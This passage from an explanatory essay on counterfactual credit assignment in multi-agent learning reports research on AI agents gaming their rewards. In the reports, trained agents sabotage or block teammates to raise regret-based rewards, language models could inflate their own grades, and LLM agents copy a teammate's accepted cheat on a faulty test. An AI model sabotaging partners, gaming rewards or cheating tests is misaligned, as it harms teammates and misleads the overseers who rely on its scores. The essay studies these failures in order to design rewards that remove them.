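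Their solution is to add some randomness, so that a losing bidder's choice occasionally matters. Suppose in a few auctions the designer ignores the competition, picks one bidder and draws a price at random between 0 and 1. The bidder gets the item at that price if it bid at least that much. A bidder with a value of 0.5 that bids 0.3 now misses the chance to buy at prices between 0.3 and 0.5, which costs it an average of 0.02 each time the designer picks it. Bidding above 0.5 would sometimes make it overpay. Bidding its true value is now strictly better than any other bid, and a learner can detect the difference.

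Aggarwal and colleagues prove that learners come to bid honestly whenever an auction has this strict preference for honesty. They also show how to modify any truthful auction to have it while changing the results only slightly, though the item sometimes goes to the wrong bidder or to nobody. A designer who uses the same auction throughout loses revenue on the order of T^(3/4) over T auctions, compared with honest bidding in the best second-price auction. Starting with a randomized auction and switching once to a second-price auction reduces the loss to about √T. For a million auctions, these terms are about 32,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants and slower-growing factors. The designer has to set the time of the switch in advance, because bidders could otherwise try to influence it.

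These results depend on the same bidders keeping the same values. Aggarwal and colleagues note earlier findings that learners do become honest in second-price auctions if everyone's value changes at random from round to round. Each bidder then wins some rounds and loses others, which provides the variety that the designer would otherwise have to add.

In some systems, participants don't know their own values in advance. A company that rents computing power may find out what a service level is worth only after using it. *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) presents a version of VCG that tries different allocations, asks customers how well each one worked and gradually learns their values. Because customers report in every round, they have many more chances to manipulate the result than in a one-time auction,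 and they can accept early losses for later gains. The mechanism is therefore only approximately truthful. In one version, the most that a customer can gain by lying over T rounds grows in proportion to T^(2/3), apart from slower-growing factors. Averaged per round, this maximum gain shrinks towards zero, but only by a factor of 10 for every thousandfold increase in the number of rounds.

Even participants who know their values and understand the rule can defeat VCG by colluding. For example, B can agree to bid nothing so that A gets the item for free. In some auctions, participants can also defeat VCG by bidding under several false identities.

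## Have trained agents been seen to do this?

Trained agents have learned to worsen a partner's results when doing so raised their own reward, though none of these agents were trained on difference rewards. The clearest cases come from ad hoc teamwork, the problem of cooperating with a partner one has never met. Researchers were trying to produce challenging practice partners, but the agents they trained learned to sabotage their teammates.

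### Practice partners rewarded for a gap

An agent that trains only with copies of itself often fails with strangers. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, therefore alternate between two kinds of training. They train a new teammate to expose the weaknesses of the agent they care about, which they call the ego agent, and then train the ego agent to cope with that teammate and all the earlier ones. The teammate's reward is based on the ego agent's regret:

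regret = V_best − V_ego

V_best is the expected return when the teammate plays with the partner that suits it best, and V_ego is the expected return when it plays with the ego agent. A teammate can increase the regret by doing better with its best partner or by doing worse with the ego agent.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a one-move game. The table gives the reward that both players share.

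| Ego agent's action | Teammate plays X | Teammate plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 0 |

Suppose the ego agent always plays B. If the teammate plays X, no partner could do better than the ego agent, so the regret is 5 − 5 = 0. If the teammate plays Y, the regret is 1 − 0 = 1. A teammate rewarded for regret therefore plays Y, even though the pair can then earn at most 1.

The difference reward subtracts another result from the team's actual reward, so an agent that harms the team also loses something itself. When A locked away the shared tool, for example, it lost 2 points of the team's reward in the same run that raised its credit. Regret instead subtracts the actual result from V_best, which comes from separate runs with another partner. A teammate can ruin every run with the ego agent without losing anything itself, so sabotage is easier to learn from regret than from difference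 rewards.

### Why requiring competence is not enough

An obvious remedy is to reward the teammate for doing well with its best partner too. Its reward is then

(V_best − V_ego) + λ · V_best

where λ sets the weight on competence. Wang and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that this guarantees a minimum level of competence. Let R_max be the highest V_best that any teammate could achieve, and R_min the lowest V_ego that any teammate could cause. A teammate that achieves R_max has a regret of at least zero, so its reward is at least λ · R_max. The teammate with the highest reward must do at least as well:

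(V_best − V_ego) + λ · V_best ≥ λ · R_max

V_ego can't be lower than R_min, so

V_best ≥ (λ · R_max + R_min) / (λ + 1)

In the one-move game, R_max is 5 and R_min is 0, so a weight of 1 guarantees a V_best of at least 2.5. The teammate does better than this guarantee. It earns 5λ by playing X and 1 + λ by playing Y, so it prefers X for any λ above 0.25.

But the theorem covers only what the teammate achieves with its best partner from the start of a run, not what it does in situations that only the ego agent gets into. Wang and colleagues built a small game to test this. Two players choose H, T or S in each of five rounds. They score 1 if both choose H or both choose T, and 0 if one chooses H and the other T. If either chooses S, they score −1 and the game ends.

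Suppose the teammate opens with H, while the ego agent opens with T and then switches to H. If the teammate keeps playing H, the pair earns 4. If it plays S in the second round, the pair earns −1. The best partner plays H from the start and earns 5 with either teammate, because it never triggers S. Ignoring discounting, the regret is 5 − 4 = 1 if the teammate cooperates and 5 − (−1) = 6 if it sabotages. The competence term adds 5λ in both cases, so no value of λ removes the incentive to sabotage.

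Wang and colleagues say that an objective encourages sabotage if a teammate can score higher by becoming incompetent in situations it reaches with the ego agent, so that no partner could do well from there. Sabotage is therefore a property of the objective, not of the behaviour. Their example is a robot chef in a narrow kitchen that stops for the rest of the episode whenever a partner comes too close. It may have learned this from an objective that puts safety first or from one that rewards regret, and an observer who saw only the robot's behaviour could not tell which.

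ROTATE measures both regret and competence from all the situations that come up in training, including those that occur only with the ego agent. A teammate that plays S after a mismatch therefore loses part of its competence reward, because even the best partner would earn −1 from that point instead of 4.

### What the trained policies did

The five-round game has 341 situations in which play can continue. In more than a third of them, teammates trained on regret from the start of each game chose S almost every time. ROTATE's teammates almost never chose S. Adding a competence term to the start-of-game regret objective made S less likely, but its average probability was still 0.21 with a weight of 5. When Wang and colleagues measured competence from the situations reached with the ego agent, a weight of 3 reduced the probability to zero.

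Similar behaviour appeared in Overcooked, a simulated kitchen in which two agents prepare and deliver dishes. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested adversarial diversity, which looks for different ways of doing the job by training a set of policies to score well with their usual partners and badly with one another. They also tested CoMeDi, a later method that tries to prevent sabotage, and their own variant, in which every policy must be the best possible response to some partner.

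| Training method | Score with usual partner | Score with another policy from the set |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity, best replies only | 240 | 240 |

When Lauffer and colleagues watched the policies play, agents from the first two methods stood in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner could not finish a dish. This suggests that the low scores came from blocking rather than from incompatible ways of cooking. The third row shows that agents can score 240 in this kitchen with either partner, so the layout did not cause the failures.

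They tested CoMeDi more directly in a coin-collecting game where both agents lost 0.1 points for every step either spent in one corner. The corner had no other use. CoMeDi's policy soon learned to go there when paired with the partner it was supposed to do badly with, and the pair finished with a large negative score.

Researchers had seen such behaviour before. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cui and colleagues of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players must lay cards in the right order. Agents trained for adversarial diversity deliberately played cards that did not fit. Sarkar and colleagues, who developed CoMeDi, described policies that cooperate in situations they know from play with their usual partner and undermine the team in other situations. A policy can learn to do this without any concept of a stranger, because an unfamiliar partner leads it into different situations,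 where bad play has earned more reward.

Saboteurs also make poor practice partners, since an agent learns little when nothing it does can succeed. Wang and colleagues compared ego agents trained by different methods by pairing each with 9 to 13 unfamiliar but competent teammates per task. One of the six tasks was Level-Based Foraging, in which two agents collect food on a grid, and the other five were Overcooked kitchens. One training method, PAIRED, rewards teammates for regret from the start of each run, while another, Minimax Return, rewards them for making the ego agent score badly.

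| Task | ROTATE | CoMeDi | PAIRED | Minimax Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging (% of food eaten) | 89.5 | 85.8 | 63.8 | 19.0 |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 145.2 | 85.8 | 107.9 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 168.3 | 186.2 | 258.6 |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 71.7 | 75.3 | 64.6 |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 111.6 | 101.6 | 77.9 |
| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 103.5 | 50.5 | 36.3 |

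ROTATE did best on every task except Asymmetric Advantages, where each agent has everything it needs to cook alone and a hostile partner can do little damage. These scores are only indirect evidence about sabotage, because the methods also differ in other ways, such as PAIRED training all its agents at the same time. A fairer comparison changed only the teammates' objective within ROTATE. Using regret from the start of each run again gave worse results than ROTATE's usual objective on every task except Asymmetric Advantages, and adding the competence term narrowed the gap on four of the six tasks. So the weaker guarantee of Theorem 1 was often good enough in practice, even though it failed in the five-round game.

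When Wang and colleagues inspected ROTATE's teammates in Counter Circuit, they found several ways of dividing the work, such as passing onions across the counter, but no blocking or hoarding.

These experiments show that standard reinforcement learning can produce harmful behaviour that is rewarded only in particular situations. The agents did not need to model their partners or predict how their partners would learn. These results make it more plausible that an agent trained on accumulated difference rewards would learn to hoard a tool, but they don't show how often this would happen or how large the reward for hoarding would have to be.

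### Steering what a partner learns

ROTATE keeps the ego agent's policy fixed while it trains a new teammate, so the teammate can't gain by holding back the ego agent's learning, in the way A gained by keeping B from practising. Lauffer and colleagues' method comes closer to what A did. It gives each agent a separate training partner, called a manipulator, which calculates how its behaviour will change the agent's next updates, much as LOLA does. Each agent tries only to score well with its manipulator, while the manipulators try to shape the agents so that the agents do badly with each other.

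In the coin game, players scored by collecting coins of the same colour. After about 10,000 episodes, the manipulators had taught the agents to start with different colours, and the agents' combined score fell. It stayed above zero because the agents responded to the mismatch by switching to matching coins.

The manipulators could also find a partner's weakness. In an Overcooked kitchen, a manipulator trained an agent to play with a fixed partner. The partner scored 240 with a copy of itself but 4.6 with the new agent. Its strategy relied on both cooks moving clockwise, and the manipulator had trained the new agent to move counterclockwise.

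A learner can therefore influence what another agent becomes good at if it can calculate the other agent's updates and has a reason to influence them. Lauffer and colleagues gave their manipulators both the ability and the reason. The manipulators did not work out for themselves that a partner's learning was worth influencing, and their reward was not counterfactual credit.

### Language models trained on removal credit

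The reward in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* is a closer match, because the Thinker receives the joint score minus what the Solver scores alone. The method can't credit the Solver this way, because without the Solver there is no answer to score.

On the MATH500 problems, pairs trained with removal credit scored 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points higher than pairs trained on a shared reward, for all four base models in the main comparison. Results on other tests were mixed. On AMC23, a small set of competition problems, removal credit raised scores by 10 to 15 points for three models and lowered them by 12.5 points for the fourth.

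These scores measure how well each pair works together. If a Solver were becoming dependent on its Thinker, its solo score would stall or fall while the joint score rose. After training, the three Solvers tested without their Thinkers scored only 1.4 to 4.6 points below the trained pairs for the same base models. If these figures come from the same training runs, they are evidence against strong dependence.

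A final score can't show how the Solver reached it, though. The method already has the Solver answer training questions alone to calculate the Thinker's credit, so anyone who runs it could plot those solo scores over time, next to the scores of a Solver trained alone.

The same researchers tested another reward, SEPO, in which the models grade themselves and each other. Both models receive +1 if the final answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong. SEPO then turns the grades into shares that add up to 1. It adds 0.2 times each model's share to that model's reward if the answer is correct, and subtracts it if the answer is wrong.

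A model could try to inflate its share of the credit by grading itself high and its partner low. Suppose grades run from 0 to 1, self-grades and partner grades count equally, and both models honestly grade themselves and each other 0.8, so each has a share of 0.5. If the Thinker instead gives itself 1 and the Solver 0, its share rises to 0.69 and its reward for a correct answer rises by about 0.04. Its reward for a wrong answer falls by the same amount, so its expected reward rises if the pair is right more than half the time. An optional step that compares each share with the average over other attempts at the same question would cancel out constant self-praise.

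The correct answer still matters far more than the grades, and SEPO's accuracy was competitive. On MATH500, SEPO matched removal credit at 59.2% with one base model and beat it by 87.0% to 84.4% with another. But a model could grade its partner unfairly without making the pair less accurate, so we can't tell from accuracy whether any model did.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys how teams of language models exploit their rewards and describes five recurring problems. Coordinating models start helpers that do nothing useful, some team members let others do the work, and models write needlessly long messages or call tools they don't need. Models that judge the work can drift along with the models they are judging. The survey does not list weakening a teammate to gain credit among these problems.

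The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that trained agents don't manipulate counterfactual credit. Of the 21 methods and systems Zhang compares, only two base credit on a counterfactual or a Shapley value, so a problem that arises only with such credit has had few chances to appear.

### When help costs the helper

Language models respond to how much credit they get for helping. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, turned Holmström's problem of effort in teams into a text game. Each of two models has a case with several options, one of which is unsafe. Only the other model can find out which one, by paying a fee and giving up a separate reward of 0.35. It can then post a warning before both models choose.

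In one experiment, Malenfant scripted the partner so that the team succeeded only if the tested model looked up the unsafe option. Success was worth 1 in total, and the model received a share α of it. With a fee of k, looking up the option pays when

α > 0.35 + k

With a fee of 0.10, for example, a model that receives 40% of the value loses 0.05 by helping, although the team gains far more. The table shows how often three models helped when their gain was just below zero, exactly zero and just above.

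| Model | Loses 0.05 by helping | Breaks even | Gains 0.05 by helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

Two other models, Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5, helped more than half the time whatever their share. Although Fable 5 had understood the payoffs perfectly, it helped in 97.9% of the decisions where helping left it worse off. In its explanations, it sometimes acknowledged the loss but gave priority to keeping the other model from an unsafe choice.

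The models in this experiment withheld help because they received too little credit for it, and counterfactual credit would solve that. The team earned 1 with the tested model's help and nothing without it, so the model's contribution would be 1, and helping would be worthwhile at any fee below 0.65. The experiment shows that some models follow the formula that determines their reward, but not that they would harm a teammate to exploit one, because the models had no way to do so and received no training during the test.

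Malenfant also used GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions to raise its score, on the full game. Muse Spark's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the share of decisions in which it looked up the unsafe option fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the training cases, the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one, and the rewritten instructions relied on this pattern. Two models that look up each other's unsafe options and choose correctly score 0.15 + 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.55. If they already know what to avoid, they can keep the separate reward and score 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.50 = 1.

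Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke the link between value and danger, and to 0% when he reversed it. On the training cases, a teammate's warning would earn almost no credit because the other model could do without it, but the same warning could decide the outcome on the altered cases. A designer who measures the subtracted term on familiar cases can therefore greatly overstate what an agent can do alone.

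Malenfant's alternative, CREDIT, does reward marginal contribution. It creates pairs of cases that look identical but have different unsafe options, so models need a warning to tell which option is unsafe. It then replays each case with and without the lookup and scores the difference, minus a penalty for the lookup. In tests with five models, the resulting instructions kept the models looking up and sharing information however Malenfant arranged the unsafe options. Muse Spark and Claude Opus completed the whole process almost perfectly, while the smaller open models often failed to use the warnings they received.

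In this example, counterfactual credit encourages agents to help each other. But the game is a weak test of manipulation, because each model has only one chance to look something up and cannot do anything earlier to make its help more necessary.

### Bad habits that pass between agents

An agent can also change how its teammates behave without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built from six language models. Agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a shared record showing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, and 4% among those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

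The effect could carry over to a new problem. Some agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem broke the rules 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. A designer who scored the first cheater by deleting only its latest message would miss this effect, because the cheater's teammates would still be following its earlier example.

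Vaid did not train the agents or give them counterfactual credit, and the first cheater had nothing to gain from being copied. The experiments therefore show that one agent can make others behave worse, but not that any agent learned to do it for a reward.

### People who rate their rivals

People sabotage each other when their rewards depend on how they rank. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (Riedl, Grad and Lettl, 2024) studied 38 million ratings by 75,000 people over ten years of design contests on the website Threadless, where contestants could anonymously rate each other's entries. Many people rated entries both in weeks when they were competing and in weeks when they weren't, so the researchers could compare how they rated with and without a prize at stake.

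Less skilled contestants tended to promote their own entries. As contestants became more skilled, they increasingly gave low ratings to their closest rivals instead, but stayed generous to people who were no threat to them. The rating rules and prizes changed during the ten years, which helped Riedl and colleagues rule out other explanations.

In their model, strong rivals make better targets because a zero takes more points away from them. Suppose a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of all the points, and three entries have 8, 8 and 4 points. The first contestant has a 40% chance. Giving the other strong entry a zero instead of the 0.8 it deserves raises that chance to 41.7%, while giving the weak entry a zero instead of 0.4 raises it to only 40.8%.

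These contests most closely resemble a setup in which a designer ranks agents against one another and keeps the best, especially if the agents can influence each other's scores, as they can in SEPO. They are a weaker parallel for counterfactual credit, because a prize is not a marginal contribution and a low rating doesn't make a rival less able. But less skilled people whom rivals had unfairly marked down were less likely to enter future contests, so the community lost some contributors, while highly skilled targets became more likely to return.

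## Which designs remove the incentive, and what do they cost?

In the shared-tool example, the team earns 11 if A shares the tool with B and then helps, and 9 if A hoards it and then helps. But A's difference rewards sum to 1 for sharing and 9 for hoarding. A repair has to make A's total higher for sharing, ideally by 2, the same margin as the team's, because A will then also weigh its other choices correctly.

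### Giving every agent the team reward

The simplest fix is to drop the subtracted term. A then receives 11 for sharing and 9 for hoarding, and it can raise its total only by raising the team's total.

Removing the incentive makes the learning signal noisier. *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) splits the signal an agent learns from into its own contribution and everyone else's, which acts as noise. Suppose 100 agents each add an independent amount to the team reward, with the same variance. Each agent's contribution then accounts for 1% of the total variance, so an agent needs about 100 times as many trials to judge its actions as it would if it saw only its own contribution.

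Sharing the reward sacrifices little performance in small teams, so a designer with three agents can probably just do that. Ben-Gal and Tong trained teams of three language models on maths problems. Over seven runs, agents with a shared reward improved by 4.6 percentage points on average, compared with 3.3 for agents with a less noisy contribution signal. With nine agents, and each signal used at its best learning rate, a contribution signal did better by 5.5 points, though the 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 20.

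A shared reward also gives every team member the same number, so designers can't use it to decide which members to keep or how to divide a payment.

### Replaying the whole episode

The designer can keep a subtracted term if A's conduct can't affect it. One way is to replace A with its default from the first step and rerun everything that follows. In the tool example, the default A leaves the tool with B and idles, and B earns 10. A's credit is then 11 − 10 = 1 for sharing and 9 − 10 = −1 for hoarding.

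The same replay also removes the incentive to send the message that drove a backup away from a project. The team could expect 9.72 with all three contributors and 8.1 without A. If A sends the misleading message, the team's expectation falls to 8.1, but a replay without A that starts before the message still has both teammates contributing and gives 8.1. A's credit therefore falls from 1.62 to 0, by the same amount as the team's loss.

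*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) contains a proof that this kind of replay leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever the baseline policy. The method compares the actual outcome with that of a second run, which starts from the same initial state but has the baseline policy choose every action. It then divides the difference among the steps of the episode. The second outcome depends only on the initial state and fresh random draws, so the actions under review can't change it.

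When the baseline is the agent's own current policy, the average update still points in the right direction, but the expected total is zero for every policy, as it is for summed own-policy credit. A designer who wants to reward or select agents by their totals therefore has to use a fixed default instead.

Replays can take a lot of computation. A team of ten needs ten extra runs per episode, one with each agent replaced. If the replay draws its own random events, the difference between the two runs can have twice the variance of a single run. The designer also needs a simulator, or a record complete enough to restore the initial state, which teams of physical robots rarely have.

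Replaying an episode without the agent takes less computation when the agent acts only once, at the beginning. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, the Thinker writes before the Solver, so having the Solver answer from the question alone replays the whole episode. These extra answers must still be scored, and the published comparisons with a shared reward don't give both methods the same amount of computation.

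The replay also has to begin before A could influence anything. If the tool stays locked from one episode to the next, a replay of the later episode starts with B already unable to use the tool.

### Charging for what the teammates lose

A designer who can't replay the episode can charge A for any fall in its teammates' stand-alone value when it happens. Let r_t be the team's reward at step t, and let V(s) be what the others could achieve without A from state s onward. A's credit at step t is

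r_t − [V(s_t) − V(s_(t+1))]

V is 10 at the start and after A shares the tool. It is 0 after A hoards the tool and at the end of the episode, when there is nothing left to earn.

| A's actions | Team total | Credit, step 1 | Credit, step 2 | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share, then help | 11 | 0 − (10 − 10) = 0 | 11 − (10 − 0) = 1 | 1 |
| Share, then idle | 10 | 0 − (10 − 10) = 0 | 10 − (10 − 0) = 0 | 0 |
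| Hoard, then help | 9 | −1 − (10 − 0) = −11 | 10 − (0 − 0) = 10 | −1 |
| Hoard, then idle | −1 | −1 − (10 − 0) = −11 | 0 − (0 − 0) = 0 | −11 |

Helping after the tool is locked away still earns A 10, as it should, but A has already paid 11 for locking it away. Across the episode, each V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except for the first and the last. The sum therefore telescopes:

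Σ_t credit_t = Σ_t r_t − V(s_1)

A's total is the team's total minus a constant, exactly as with the whole-episode replay, but A receives a signal at every step.

The credit summed from any later step t onward equals the team's remaining reward minus V(s_t). So a learner that scores an action by all the credit that follows it is using the team's return minus a single baseline, fixed before the action. Summed difference rewards subtract a new term at every later step, and A's earlier actions can lower all of these terms.

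The telescoping total still includes the teammates' luck. If B's output at step 2 varies randomly by 5 points, so does A's total. A designer who rewards A with this total exposes A to the whole team's risk.

### A known form of reward shaping

This credit is a case of potential-based reward shaping, a way to add hints to a learner's reward without changing what is best for it. Careless hints can backfire. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, recall a program that was supposed to ride a bicycle to a destination. It earned a bonus for each moment it stayed upright, and learned to ride in circles. Potential-based shaping instead assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

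F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

when the learner moves from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, a circle brings the rider back to the same potential and earns nothing. The charge for lost stand-alone value is this formula with Φ = V and γ = 1.

With discounting, the formula must include γ. At γ = 0.9, the team's discounted return is 9.9 for sharing and 8 for hoarding, a gap of 1.9, and the correct formula gives A the same gap. Leaving out γ widens A's gap to 2.9, so A would give up too much team reward to preserve B's abilities.

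Kapoor and colleagues state the theorem for several agents. If every agent's extra reward has this form, the game keeps the same Nash equilibria, which are the combinations of policies where no agent gains by deviating alone. Any other form can change the equilibria in at least one game. Devlin and colleagues infer that difference rewards must change the equilibria of some task. The tool example is such a task, because A's best plan changes from sharing to hoarding and B has no decision to make. Even when the equilibria stay the same, shaping can change which one the agents learn.

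Devlin and colleagues propose two ways to combine shaping with counterfactuals. The first, Counterfactual as Potential or CaP, gives agent i

G + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ(s) = G(s_-i)

where G(s_-i) is the team's score in state s without agent i. The difference reward subtracts this score for the new state, so an agent loses credit by entering a state where the others do well. CaP adds it on entry and subtracts it on exit. This preserves the equilibria of the team reward.

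CaP's potential is the others' current score, whereas V is everything they could still achieve. If B produces nothing before step 2, its score after step 1 is zero whether or not A hoarded the tool. CaP then gives A −1 for hoarding and 0 for sharing at step 1, followed by 10 or 11 for helping. These totals are correct, but they only reproduce the shared reward, and A gets no early warning about the tool.

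The other method, DRiP, adds a hand-written potential, Φ, to the difference reward. In the tool example, this changes A's totals to 1 − Φ(s_1) for sharing and 9 − Φ(s_1) for hoarding, so hoarding still earns A 8 points more than sharing. DRiP guarantees only that agents learn a policy they could also have learned from difference rewards alone.

Yet DRiP performed best in the experiments. In one task, 100 agents chose among five sections of a beach, each most enjoyable with seven visitors, and DRiP agents settled on a solution 23.8 times as fast as agents with plain difference rewards. In another, four agents searched a large grid for points of interest, and DRiP raised performance by 196%. CaP did better than the team reward alone in both kinds of task. Devlin and colleagues recommend CaP when designers need the guarantee and DRiP otherwise. But neither task gave agents anything like a tool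 to hoard, so the results measure how fast and how well the agents learned, not the risk of inflated credit.

### The economic version

Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, arrived at nearly the same formula for payments. They extend the VCG mechanism with Clarke's term to participants who receive new private information in every period. Let θ_t be everyone's information at time t, W(θ_t) the highest expected value the whole group can achieve from then on, and W_-i(θ_t) the same without participant i. With δ as the discount factor and E as the expectation, i's flow marginal contribution is

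m_i(θ_t) = W(θ_t) − W_-i(θ_t) − δE[W(θ_(t+1)) − W_-i(θ_(t+1))]

When the planner follows the best plan, W(θ_t) − δE[W(θ_(t+1))] is simply the value the group creates in the current period. If we call that r_t, the formula becomes

m_i(θ_t) = r_t − [W_-i(θ_t) − δE[W_-i(θ_(t+1))]]

This is the charge for lost stand-alone value, with W_-i in place of V and an average over what might happen next.

Bergemann and Välimäki illustrate the mechanism with a facility that can complete one task per period. Suppose three participants have tasks worth 10, 7 and 4, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. The most valuable task goes first. Without it, the other two tasks would be worth 7 + 0.9 × 4 = 10.6. Waiting one period reduces their value to 9.54, so the first participant pays the difference, 1.06. In a one-time auction for a single slot, the first participant would pay 7, because the second would lose its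 chance altogether.

The mechanism makes honest reporting each participant's best choice after any history, provided the others report honestly. The proof assumes that each participant's private information develops independently of the others', that everyone knows the probabilities governing it, that δ is below 1, and that the planner chooses what happens while participants only report. Bergemann and Välimäki note that Athey and Segal (2007) allow hidden actions in a related model.

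Hidden actions matter here because the payment uses a forecast of the others' future value. Suppose the planner expects B to keep the tool, but A secretly locks it away. The forecast loss to B is zero, so A receives −1 at step 1 and 10 at step 2, and hoarding is again worth 9. The shaping formula avoids this by using the V of the state that actually follows, but somebody then has to measure what B can still do.

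The two formulas also need a starting value that the agent couldn't influence. If A damages B's equipment before the first period, A lowers V(s_1) and raises its own total. Ng and colleagues discuss similar requirements for a tax on social harm, where a central authority has to know the cost of the harm quite accurately and be able to collect the tax.

Bergemann and Välimäki point out that a planner can postpone payments without changing the incentives, as long as their present value stays the same and everyone can rely on them being made. One reason to charge immediately is that a company might withdraw its agent after step 1.

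### When V is itself an estimate

The designer usually has to learn V from experience. Mistakes in V are harmless by themselves, because any fixed function of the state telescopes. Suppose the designer wrongly believes that B alone could earn 6 with the tool instead of 10. A's total becomes 11 − 6 = 5 for sharing and 9 − 6 = 3 for hoarding, so sharing still gives A 2 more.

The estimate must not change between a state's two appearances in the sum. Suppose V is 10 when A shares the tool, but the designer relearns it before step 2 and gets 4. A's credit for helping rises from 1 to 7. If A can make B look incompetent between the two measurements, A gains 6 without helping anyone. For potentials that change over time, Devlin and colleagues evaluate a state when the agent enters it and use that same number when the agent leaves. They also require a potential of zero at the end of every episode.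 If the designer left V at 10 in a final state where B has the tool, A would give up as much as 10 points of team reward to finish in that state.

These rules prevent manipulation only within a single episode. Between episodes, the designer may re-estimate V from teammates whose learning A has affected, so A can lower the constant that the designer subtracts next time, even if every charge within every episode is correct. In the example where B improves only by practice, with each task as a separate episode, V(s_1) is 0.2 if A has kept B from practising and 0.8 otherwise. Over 100 tasks, A again collects 70 in the first case and 10 in the second.

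The designer could fix V once and never update it, or run one account through the whole of training, so that B's skill is part of the state and only the first day's V remains in the total. With the single account, A gains nothing over the full period, but the final V must be zero and a learner has to connect actions with consequences many episodes apart.

### Archived teammates

The designer can also save a copy of each teammate before A can affect it, and use these copies to measure the subtracted term. In the practice example, the saved copy of B has a fixed success rate of 20%. A's credit over 100 tasks is therefore 70 whether or not the real B gets to practise, so A gains nothing by holding B back.

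A gains nothing from helping B either, unless the designer counts the tasks A misses. If A misses 20 of the 100 tasks, the team can expect 88 successes with a trained B and 76 with an untrained one. Without A, the archived B could expect 20 successes across all 100 tasks. If A's credit is the team's total minus that 20, A gets 68 for letting B practise and 56 for preventing it. The difference of 12 equals the team's gain from training B.

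Using archived teammates doesn't by itself remove the incentive to hoard in the tool example. An archived copy of B that starts at step 2 with the tool locked away is just as helpless as the B it replaces, so summed credit is still 9 for hoarding and 1 for sharing. The designer also has to restore the original surroundings, which means replaying the whole run from the time the teammates were archived.

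An old copy also becomes a worse baseline as the real team improves. Ben-Gal and Tong show that a baseline adds noise in proportion to its squared distance from the best baseline. If the best baseline in the practice example is the team's average success rate of 0.9, the squared distance is 0.01 with a trained B, 0.49 with the archived B and 0.81 with no baseline. The archived B is still a little better than no baseline, but it overstates A's present value because a trained B could now do most of the task itself. A designer deciding whether to keep A would therefore need a current comparison too.

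The designer can also use saved copies for monitoring, by testing the teammates alone at regular intervals and comparing them with copies that kept learning without A. In the practice example, B would stay at 20% while the comparison copy rose to 80%, which a few dozen tests would reveal. Smaller effects need more tests. A difference between 75% and 80% reaches two standard errors only after about 550 tests of each version.

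A low solo score should prompt an investigation rather than an automatic penalty, because teammates who divide the work sensibly may also lose skills they no longer need. ROTATE's experiments with saboteurs showed that tests that always begin from an ordinary starting position can miss damage that appears only in situations the agent brings about.

### Using credit only as a baseline

The remaining repair leaves the counterfactual unchanged but restricts how the designer uses it. Each decision's score is everything the team goes on to earn, minus a baseline that the decision can't affect. In the tool example, a baseline of 10 gives +1 for sharing and −1 for hoarding. Any other constant baseline preserves this gap of 2. The 10 that A later earns for helping is not added to the score for hoarding.

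Recent methods for language models rely on this principle. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores several attempts at a problem by their combined coverage, and credits each attempt with the coverage that would disappear without it. The subtracted coverage comes entirely from the other attempts, so the average update doesn't change. *DeltaTrace* (2026) states the corresponding result for the own-policy default. This result requires one fixed policy for everything that follows, so it covers an action's effects within an episode but not its effects on what teammates later learn.

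A baseline that keeps the update unbiased can still be noisy to compute. Ben-Gal and Tong measured this noise in their routed teams, where only the answer the router picks earns a score. The exact removal contribution had 26% of the noise of a shared reward early in training and 48% at the end. But the designer has to estimate what the unpicked answers would have earned, and the standard estimate divides by the router's probability of picking each one. Those probabilities shrank as the router grew more confident, and the estimate's noise rose from 1.9 to 15.4 times that of the shared reward. A modified signal without that division in the baseline had 73% of the shared reward's noise overall.

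GRPO, a popular method for training language models, can undo the benefit because it rescales the signals from each group of attempts by their spread. With this rescaling, the modified signal was 1.92 times as noisy as the shared reward. The main experiments in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* also use GRPO, but the paper's proof that the credit is unbiased only covers the credit before rescaling.

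A designer who follows this rule also must not use the logged credits to measure performance, because agents that hoard tools would look best. To choose between two versions of A, the designer can put each into the same team and compare the team's totals, 11 and 9. If those totals have a standard deviation of 5, the 2-point gap equals two standard errors after about 50 runs of each version. Each team must start afresh with its own copies of the teammates.

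### Which repair closes which route

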